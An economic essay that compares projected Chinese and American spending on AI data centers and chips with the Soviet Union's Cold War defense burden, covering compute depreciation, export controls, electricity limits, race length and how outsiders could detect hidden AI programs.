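Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. China's GDP is a little over 140 trillion yuan, so the 2026 investment would be about 0.65 percent of GDP. Rhodium estimates that the Chinese buildout is 15 to 20 percent as large as the American one in dollars.

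The gap looks smaller when measured in electrical capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centers in China, against 56 in the United States. Many of these buildings predate the AI boom, and a data center without the latest chips costs much less per gigawatt. Published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15, so the spending figures are probably the more reliable comparison.

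Rhodium's figure of 932 billion yuan includes both private and state money. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which are private, had total capital spending of 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The figure also covers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which the state controls. Because these three sell services and borrow from banks as private companies do, their investment is only partly government spending.

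Chinese state money is easier to identify in chips. The Lowdown Blog (2025) reproduced a press report that the government had spent nearly $100 billion since 2014 through a chip industry fund usually called the Big Fund. That is only about $8 billion a year, but it buys control as well as factories. In June 2026 the fund became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker (Cao, 2026).

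State-owned financial companies also invest. *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (Li, 2026) describes a new 5 billion yuan chip fund to which a single state-owned insurer planned to contribute 4.999 billion. Such a fund is formally private equity, though almost all its money comes from the state.

Venture capital has also shifted toward state funding since private investors pulled back in 2021. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* found that government-led funds supplied 41 percent of the money in Chinese private equity and venture funds in 2023, up from 30 percent in 2020. Including state-owned companies raises the 2023 share to 78 percent. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors have led some of the largest funding rounds for AI companies. But Rhodium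 expects any further increase in state-led investment to go mainly to chips rather than to the companies developing the most advanced models.

Adding China's larger official programs to company spending gives a rough upper limit on its AI effort. The government's whole science and technology budget for 2025 was 1.24 trillion yuan, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, or about 0.9 percent of GDP. Caixin Global (2025) reported a separate instrument of 500 billion yuan, financed by three state policy banks, for AI and other favored sectors. That is another 0.35 percent, though the banks provide it only once. With company spending of 0.65 percent, the total is about 1.9 percent of GDP. This total leaves out local funds and cheap loans, but it includes a great deal of science and construction unrelated to AI.

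Even China's industrial policy as a whole is much smaller than the Soviet defense burden. *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), estimates the yearly cost of cash subsidies, tax breaks, and cheap credit and land at about 4 percent of GDP. At China's current GDP, that is about 5.6 trillion yuan, six times this year's AI investment, spread across every favored industry.

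The same paper estimates that the policies have lowered China's total factor productivity by about 1.2 percent by drawing labor and capital to the wrong companies. This loss is to the level of productivity and does not grow each year, so it is modest for a program of that size. A program four times as large could well do more than four times the damage, because it would have to draw resources from much more productive uses.

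### Published estimates of how far AI budgets could rise

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that worldwide AI investment would grow from about $150 billion that year to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Spending has so far exceeded his projections. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year.

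If the United States paid the full $8 trillion, it would spend about a fifth of its 2030 GDP, a larger share than the Soviet Union spent on defense in most years. The peacetime precedents Aschenbrenner cites were much smaller. British railway investment in the 1840s, one of the largest, totaled about 40 percent of a year's GDP over a decade, or 4 percent a year.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) used the largest American state research programs as benchmarks for the budget of a national AI project. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, a share equal to $122 billion a year in 2025. The Apollo Moon program peaked at about 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. They calculated that with a budget of that size, a national project that pooled the country's AI chips could train a model by the end of 2027 using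 about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Private spending has since passed both budgets. In the third quarter of 2026, the four largest builders spent almost as much as Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project would have in a year. But the chips are divided among competing companies and do many jobs besides training, so the spending has not produced the single pool of computing power that the calculation assumed. China's AI investment, at 0.65 percent of GDP, is between the Manhattan and Apollo shares.

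*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives the highest estimate based on a count of actual projects. It projects that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2032. These data centers and work on later projects would cost $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. By Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison, that is a larger share of GDP than the country's canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms required.

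Companies can no longer pay for growth on this scale from their own income. The four largest builders had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past twelve months, 70 percent less than a year earlier. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending by those four and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies can borrow more, but only as long as lenders expect AI to pay for itself.

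The four companies' capital spending has grown by about 70 percent a year since 2024. If it kept growing that fast while GDP grew by 5 percent a year in current prices, it would reach 15 percent of US GDP around 2030. However, growth is likely to slow. Fitzgerald expects spending of about $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of less than 40 percent, and at that rate it would not reach 15 percent of GDP until about 2033.

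Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued in 2025 that investment trends could continue until 2030 unless investors lost confidence, governments intervened, or chips or power ran short. But none of these works explains in detail how a country would spend 15 percent of its output on AI. Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6 percent is the largest share for which anyone has listed what would be built.

### Fifteen percent of output

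Fifteen percent of US GDP, which is about $33.6 trillion, is $5 trillion a year, or six times Furman's broad measure of current investment. Fifteen percent of China's GDP is 21 trillion yuan, or about $3.1 trillion, more than 22 times what Rhodium expects Chinese companies to invest in AI infrastructure this year.

A round number makes the rest of the arithmetic easier to follow. An economy of $20 trillion, slightly smaller than China's, would spend $3 trillion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of an AI data center at $41 billion per gigawatt, including the chips, so the first year's money would buy about 73 gigawatts:

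3,000 ÷ 41 ≈ 73

That is more than all the data centers operating in the United States at the end of 2026. At the prices Berg and Ho used, and with a fifth of the money spent on things other than hardware, $3 trillion would buy the computing power of 50 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI put the whole world's AI computing power in May 2026 at about 20 million H100s.

A real program would get less for its money, at least at first. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that even at today's level of demand, prices had climbed for memory chips and other parts that go directly into data centers. If average costs doubled, $3 trillion would buy about 37 gigawatts, and factories might not be able to supply enough chips even for that.

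### The long-run compute stock

AI chips go out of use within a few years, so a country cannot simply add up what it has spent to find out how much computing power it has. The compute stock is the value of the AI chips and data centers in working use at a given time. New purchases raise it and retirements lower it. When a state spends a fixed share of its output, the stock eventually settles at a fixed ratio to output, just as the capital stock does in the standard growth model:

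compute stock = yearly spending ÷ (retirement rate + output growth)

Suppose 25 percent of the stock retires each year and output grows by 4 percent:

3 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 10.3

The stock levels off at about $10.3 trillion, or half of a year's GDP, and from then on grows only as fast as the economy. (Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for the United States is also $10.3 trillion, but that is eight years of total spending, including what companies will spend on chips that retire before 2032.)

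Starting from nothing, the share of the long-run stock in place after t years is

1 − e^(−(0.25 + 0.04)t)

which reaches 90 percent after about eight years. By then most of the budget goes to standing still. Once the stock has leveled off, retirements take 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or 86 percent, of each year's spending. Of every $3 trillion, about $2.6 trillion replaces retired equipment and $0.4 trillion keeps the stock growing with the economy.

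These results depend heavily on the retirement rate, which is uncertain. Alphabet, Google's parent company, depreciates its servers and networking equipment over six years, or about 17 percent a year. Berg and Ho assumed four years, or 25 percent a year. Both are lifetimes used for accounting, and a chip may work for longer. But an owner short of electricity may scrap a working chip early because a new one can do more computing with the same power.

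| Retirement rate | Long-run stock | Years to build 90% | Share of spending on replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $21.4 trillion | 16.4 | 71% |
| 17% (six-year life) | $14.5 trillion | 11.1 | 81% |
| 25% (four-year life) | $10.3 trillion | 7.9 | 86% |
| 33% (three-year life) | $8.0 trillion | 6.2 | 89% |
| 50% (two-year life) | $5.6 trillion | 4.3 | 93% |

The formula assumes that the same fraction of the stock retires every year, regardless of age. If every chip instead worked for exactly four years and then stopped, the long-run stock would be slightly larger, at about $11.1 trillion. The program would reach that level in four years instead of approaching it over eight or more.

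Buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips. Alphabet gives its data centers useful lives of 7 to 40 years. In Van Nieuwerburgh's cost breakdown, about two thirds of a new AI campus is computing equipment and one third is buildings and power. Suppose the program's working stock keeps that ratio, and 25 percent of the computing equipment and 5 percent of the buildings and power equipment retire each year. The stock then levels off at about $13.4 trillion, including $9 trillion of computing equipment, and replacement takes 82 percent of spending. Longer-lived buildings make the program somewhat larger, but it still has to replace most of its chips every few years.

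The stock would also shrink quickly if the state stopped buying chips. At a retirement rate of 25 percent, about half of it would be gone in just under three years.

### The effect of cheaper computation

The calculation so far values each chip at what it cost when new, but a dollar buys more computing power every year. Berg and Ho assumed a yearly gain of 30 percent. At that rate, $1 million would buy almost 14 times as much computing power in ten years as it does today. A budget that mostly replaces old chips would therefore still add a great deal of computing power, because each new chip would be more powerful than the one it replaces.

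To measure the stock by its computing power, one can ask what it would cost to buy the same power new at current prices. The rate of improvement then goes into the denominator, as 0.26, the natural logarithm of 1.3:

3 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.26) ≈ 5.4

The program's chips would have cost $10.3 trillion when new, but an equally powerful set would cost only $5.4 trillion. Total computing power would grow by about 35 percent a year, with 30 percentage points coming from better chips and the rest from budget growth. Replacing retired chips would account for 86 percent of each year's purchases measured in dollars, but only about 45 percent measured in computing power.

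The retirement rate also matters less when chips improve quickly. Raising it from 25 to 50 percent lowers the stock by 46 percent measured in dollars but by only 31 percent measured in computing power, because the retired chips are the older, less powerful ones.

Growth of 35 percent a year is still slow by recent standards. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, mostly because their owners bought more and better chips. A state that moved quickly to 15 percent of output would match or exceed that pace for a few years while it built up its stock of chips. After that it could not keep raising the share, and its computing power would grow little faster than chips improved. If chips stopped improving, its computing power would grow by only 4 percent a year.

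Cheaper computation also reduces the advantage of having started early. With these inputs, chips bought in the last four years would supply 89 percent of the program's computing power. A rival that started from nothing, with access to the same chips and the same annual spending, would therefore have 89 percent as much computing power after four years, even if the first country had been spending 15 percent of its output for decades.

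## Where the comparison with a state AI program holds and where it fails

Writers on AI often mention the Cold War, but few compare the AI race with what the arms race cost the Soviet Union, and the best-known comparisons don't use estimates of the defense burden. Writers mostly present the claim that one side could exhaust the other as Cold War history. Chronicles' *The Computing Arms Race of Cold War 2.0*, for example, credits Ronald Reagan's arms race with driving the Soviet Union to the edge of bankruptcy and warns that the spending and risks of the AI race could far exceed those of the 1980s. Sen and Pradhan (2025), in *Star Wars Syndrome*, likened the $500 billion Stargate data-center project to Reagan's planned missile shield. These comparisons rest on the popular view that the arms race brought down the Soviet Union, which fits poorly with the timing of events and with estimates of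 Soviet spending.

Long before the current AI boom, some Chinese commentators saw a threat in the story that the arms race exhausted the Soviet Union. In 2011 Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, spoke of learning from the Soviet-American arms race. In the Hong Kong newspaper commentary *Gates Should Learn Lessons from Cold War*, Huang (2011) took this to mean that China would fall, as the Soviet Union had, if it spent beyond its limits.

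The closest argument to a claim that AI spending could exhaust a state is in a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (2026), which the Chinese site Huxiu translated. They argue that the decisive question may be who can afford the race, not who first builds human-level AI. Their main precedent is Britain, which launched the battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906 and made its own fleet obsolete. British naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was introducing old-age pensions. They think a great power can manage only two of three things at once: technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare. They apply this warning to both the United States and China, and note that the US government spent more on interest in 2024 ($881 billion) than on defense ($874 billion).

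In a separate paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) concludes that the United States cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race with anyone and should negotiate AI arms control with China. The economist Andrew Watt objects that the *Foreign Affairs* essay confuses debt with real resources. A government that borrows in its own currency can deal with its debts, but it cannot produce electricians or chips by printing money. The Soviet record supports Watt on this point, since the defense burden mattered because of the goods and people it took.

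In *China's AI Strategy*, Di, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, expects the United States, rather than China, to overspend. Di predicted in September 2025 that the American AI bubble would burst by 2030, and urged China to win foreign users with state subsidies, even at a loss. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) also suggested that China could gain from a crash.

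### What AI earns

A tank earns nothing after delivery, apart from occasional export sales, while an AI chip can serve paying customers every day. If AI pays for itself, a state could sustain its spending on AI much more easily than the Soviet Union could sustain its military spending.

AI revenue is growing quickly but from a low base. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and it has grown since. According to Ferguson, if the largest American companies invest $9 trillion over five years, a 10 percent return would require $900 billion of profit a year after energy and depreciation. That implies about $2.7 trillion of annual revenue, or 8 percent of US GDP. The high revenues of chipmakers such as Nvidia do not show that AI is profitable, because that money is other companies' spending on AI.

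Evidence on AI's productivity effects is mixed and comes mostly from older systems. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant let customer-support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. In a late-2024 survey of American workers, people who used generative AI reported saving about 5 percent of their working time, which comes to 1.4 percent when averaged over all workers. But Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Today's systems can do far more than those studied, so the gains are probably larger now. However, no study has yet found an economy-wide gain that would justify spending 15 percent of output on AI.

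Such a program would have to earn a great deal because chips go out of use so quickly. To break even, a stock of equipment must cover both its own replacement and the return the money could have earned elsewhere:

output needed each year = stock × (retirement rate + required return)

A $20 trillion economy that spends $3 trillion a year on AI eventually accumulates a compute stock worth $10.3 trillion. If 25 percent of the stock is retired each year and the required return is 8 percent, the stock must add about $3.4 trillion a year to output, or 17 percent of GDP. Buildings and machinery of the same value that wear out at 3 percent a year would need to add only $1.1 trillion.

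American and Chinese companies are pursuing this return differently. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Americans expect large and imminent productivity gains from the most advanced models, while China spreads smaller investments across manufacturing and consumer services. The Chinese approach risks less money, but it would give a state little reason to spend close to 15 percent of output.

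### Reserving compute for the state

The advantage over weapons shrinks as the state reserves more of the compute stock for military work. If it reserves half, the other half has to earn 66 cents a year on each dollar of equipment, instead of 33, for the program to break even. If it reserves everything, the program becomes a defense burden of 15 percent, and the economy gains only from spillovers.

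Research is a partial exception, because one successful calculation can benefit every factory that uses the result. Much of that benefit would be lost if a laboratory kept its results secret. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would push AI resources toward less socially useful work. Reserving chips for the state could also slow the technology's progress, as a lack of civilian customers may have slowed Soviet chipmaking.

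A state has less need to reserve compute than to stockpile weapons. Soviet arms factories kept idle capacity for a future war, but a commercial data center can earn money until a crisis and then switch to government work within hours, if it is secure enough. Many models also have both civilian and military uses. In 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. According to Ferguson, Anthropic gave more than 50 organizations access so they could protect their software, though an attacker could have used the same ability to break into it.

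A government with plenty of compute may therefore get most of the compute's military value while still letting civilians use it. It would close access if it feared theft or sabotage more than it valued the income from civilian use, as the Soviet leadership usually did.

### Chips, electricity and engineers

A state can spend 15 percent of its output on AI only if there is enough to buy, and China could not now buy enough chips. A $3 trillion budget could in theory buy 50 million H100-equivalents in its first year, but Epoch AI counted only 20 million worldwide in May 2026. Colin Kahl estimates in Foreign Affairs that American companies have roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent. If the 10 percent share applies to Epoch AI's count, Chinese companies have about 2 million H100-equivalents.

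American export controls are the main reason. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and China cannot buy them. Without them, Chinese factories make fewer advanced chips, and at higher cost. The rules on finished chips have changed more often. The Trump administration blocked and then permitted sales of Nvidia's H20, and in December 2025 it agreed to allow the more powerful H200, while still barring sales of the best chips to China. The Chinese government has also pressed its companies not to buy from Nvidia, because it wants them to use Chinese chips.

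China's output of AI chips is growing from a small base. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has roughly four fifths of the computing power of an H100, so the year's production would equal about half a million H100s, or 1 percent of what the $3 trillion budget could buy. Other Chinese chips would add to the total, but even several times Huawei's planned output would leave nearly all of the budget unspent.

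More money would not quickly remove this limit. ASML sold only 44 EUV machines in 2024, for 8.3 billion euros, a small sum compared with a national AI budget. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret Chinese program had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If the program succeeds, Chinese spending could rise much faster in the 2030s than it can now.

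In the United States, electricity is likely to run short before chips do. The table estimates how much power each country would need if it kept spending 15 percent of GDP on AI. It uses Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $41 billion per gigawatt and a retirement rate of 25 percent, and assumes that output grows 4 percent a year and the data centers run at full power.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
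| Yearly spending | $5 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| Capacity built in the first year | 122 gigawatts | 76 gigawatts |
| Capacity once the stock levels off | 421 gigawatts | 261 gigawatts |
| Electricity used each year | 3,700 terawatt-hours | 2,300 terawatt-hours |
| Share of present national generation | 84% | 22% |

China's share is lower partly because it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. It has also tried to put data centers where power is plentiful. The Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America’s hidden arms race with China* (2026) describes an initiative that has moved computing facilities toward the energy-rich western provinces since 2022.

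Skilled people are also scarce. Ferguson counts the elite AI engineers and scientists in the hundreds, and expects shortages of electricians and other workers who can build data centers. A state can train electricians in a few years, but spending more may not produce more of the best researchers, although the Soviet Union did train scientists in large numbers.

Money is more plausibly the tighter limit in the United States, where companies can buy the best chips and build their own gas-fired power stations. The largest builders are already close to spending all of their operating cash flow. A government could use taxes to spend more, but it would soon face the same shortage of electricity.

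A state AI program faces physical limits similar to those on the Soviet military buildup. Soviet budgets, too, could grow faster than factories could supply castings and chips. A US-led coalition also embargoed computer technology (Leese 2023, *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*), much as export controls now keep the best chips from China. But Soviet industry could make nearly everything its army needed, so military spending could reach 15 percent of output. A Chinese AI program that depended on chips it could not buy would stall at a much lower share, which would also limit the damage to the rest of the economy.

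### What China could move into compute

China is not a command economy in the Soviet sense. Private companies compete, markets set most prices, and the country trades with the whole world. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls it a command economy, meaning that the government can override worries about lost jobs or intellectual property. The government does have that power, but it uses it in an economy that still relies on markets.

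China also invests far more of its output than the Soviet Union did. In 2024 investment and household consumption were each about 40 percent of China's GDP, compared with 27 and 60 percent in the CIA's figures for the Soviet Union in 1973. Taking 15 percent of GDP from Chinese households would cut their consumption by more than a third. If it all came from investment instead, investment would still be about 25 percent of GDP, close to the Soviet level, and households would not have to consume less at first.

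China's investment in property development has already fallen from 14.8 trillion yuan in 2021 to 8.3 trillion in 2025. The drop of 6.5 trillion yuan is about seven times what Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026. The slump freed builders, steel and cement that data centers and power stations can use.

A Soviet-sized program would need 21 trillion yuan a year. Even if China stopped all remaining property development, it would still have to take almost 13 trillion yuan from factories, railways, power grids and other projects. Cutting investment in the power grid would be self-defeating because the data centers would need it, and cutting investment in factories would eventually reduce the exports that pay for imported equipment. Construction also employs around 40 million migrant workers, few of whom could find work in a chip plant.

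The long-run cost depends on what the displaced investment would have produced. In the standard growth model, with capital's share at one third, reducing investment from 40 to 25 percent of GDP eventually lowers output by about a fifth:

√(25 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.79

The comparison assumes that the compute produces nothing, as if the state had reserved all of it for military use. It also assumes that the roads, apartments and factories given up to fund the compute would have been worth building. Many would not have been. China has empty housing and little-used railways, much as the Soviet Union had costly coal mines, and giving up poor investments does little harm.

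Redirected investment could still be wasted. The IMF estimates that Chinese industrial policy already wastes some labor and capital, and local officials would have strong reasons to build data centers whether or not anyone needed them. Fortune (2025) reported that China's main planning agency was warning against disorderly competition in AI and promising better national planning. In an introduction to Di's essay, the analyst Rebecca Arcesati writes that China may have an AI bubble of its own, but that its economy is built to tolerate inefficiency and falling profits. This tolerance would help China keep spending for longer than private investors would, but it would also let bad projects survive, as it did in the Soviet Union.

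Foreign trade should be an even larger advantage, but foreign companies are not free to sell China the best chips. China's surplus on trade in goods passed $1 trillion in 2025, equal to about a third of the cost of a program that takes 15 percent of GDP. Chips are the part of the program that most needs imports, and because of the limits on sales, extra money helps least there.

China could reach a high level of AI spending with less hardship than the Soviet Union endured, at least for several years. The same would not be true of the United States, which invests little more than a fifth of its GDP. Taking 15 percent of GDP out of American investment would leave too little to replace worn-out capital, so most of the money would have to come from consumption, other government spending or foreign lenders.

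### How long a contest might last

Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) contrasts the Manhattan Project, a sprint to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, with the arms race against the Soviet Union that followed, an expensive stalemate that lasted decades. The Soviet defense burden is a useful benchmark only if the AI race turns out to resemble the stalemate.

People who expect a short race usually argue that AI will soon speed up its own development. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* forecast that superintelligence would leave older militaries hopelessly outclassed within years, and that the leading country's economy would far outgrow its rivals' within a decade at most. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, as saying that the United States could close a missile gap during the Cold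 War by building more missiles, but that a country that fell behind in self-improving AI might never catch up. Anthropic's forecast is less extreme. In May 2026 it called for policies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thought would be enormously advantageous by 2028.

Lawfare argues that AI has no endpoint like the Moon landing, and that AI capabilities will spread even faster than weapons did. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* describes an indefinite race in which relative position matters throughout and any win or loss can be reversed. Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, reports that Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay on Gwern.net, asks what a country would gain from arriving a year or two early if it then stood by while its rivals caught up.

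Leads have so far been short. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a witness at a congressional hearing who said the usual estimate had put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, a small gap for a country with a seventh as much computing power. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, and Ferguson thought OpenAI might have done so almost at once. But people still did most AI research when these leads arose. If AI takes over that work, past leads will be a poor guide to how long future ones last.

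The loss of output depends heavily on which side is right. The table shows how much lower China's output would be if it moved 15 percent of GDP from ordinary investment to compute that produced nothing. It uses the same growth model and assumes that each year output grows by 5 percent and ordinary capital wears out by 3 percent.

| Length of the program | Output lost by the end |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 4% |
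| 10 years | 9% |
| 20 years | 14% |
| 40 years | 19% |

Almost any large economy could bear the first of these losses. Speed would matter more than endurance in a contest that short, so the Second World War is a better guide than the Soviet Union's four decades. The United States nearly tripled its defense share between 1941 and 1942 and did not have to sustain that level for decades. At a retirement rate of 25 percent, a program that starts from nothing would reach about 69 percent of its long-run compute stock after four years, provided that chips and power are available. Physical limits on chips and power would therefore probably decide a short race before any economy was exhausted.

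Leaders would not know how long the race would last. They could plan for a four-year effort, find no clear winner and keep spending because their rival did. Or they could agree to stop. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, reported in November that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned to continue talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen. Ferguson points out that the Soviet Union would not limit its nuclear weapons until it caught up in the 1970s, but he thinks China has reason to negotiate early because it is behind and vulnerable.

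### Whether outsiders would notice

Before 1976 the CIA underestimated Soviet defense spending by about half, mostly because it had the wrong prices. Observers trying to estimate a state's hidden AI spending would have some better tools. Large data centers show up in satellite images, along with their cooling equipment and power lines. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that print them. Unlike Soviet weapons, most AI chips have a market price.

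Electricity sets an upper limit on the computing a site can do. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a gigawatt can run roughly 700,000 of them:

1,000,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 714,000

An analyst who knows only a data center's power supply has to guess which chips are inside, and newer chips can do several times as much work with the same electricity. This guess plays the same role as the CIA's ruble-dollar ratio, and if it is wrong by a factor of two, so is the estimate of computing power. Cost estimates would have a similar weakness, because Chinese chip factories may lose money on every chip and receive cheap land, power and credit to make up for it, as Soviet arms factories did.

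Recent estimates of China's AI chip supply vary widely. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A Bloomberg report three months later implied about 300,000 of the leading model alone. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Huawei also used front companies to get the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make chips for it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that Huawei obtained more than 2 million of the main processor pieces this way before the supply stopped.

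Observers can also overestimate a rival. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wrote that Chinese spending on generative AI would reach 33 percent of the world's AI investment by 2027. Rhodium's estimate that the Chinese buildout is 15 to 20 percent of the American one makes that very unlikely. Singh's *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead, so the published numbers come from people who profit from them. That claim is fair for the quality of unreleased models but too strong for data centers, which outsiders can count.

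Whether a state could hide an AI program depends most on the program's size. A $20 trillion economy that spent 15 percent of its output on AI would build about 73 gigawatts of data centers a year, and no state could hide that. A secret program costing 0.1 percent of output would need only about half a gigawatt a year. A country like China could hide that among its ordinary data centers, since published estimates of their total capacity already differ widely.

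It would be harder to see what the computing is used for than how much of it there is. The Soviet government hid weapons purchases in the civilian budget, but tanks were still recognizable in photographs. A data center looks the same from above whether it is used to run a shopping service or design weapons, and a state could switch between the two without changing the hardware. Inspectors inside the building could learn more, but *The Manhattan Trap* points to a standard obstacle to arms control, which is that a state may prefer to pay for the race if inspection would expose security secrets.
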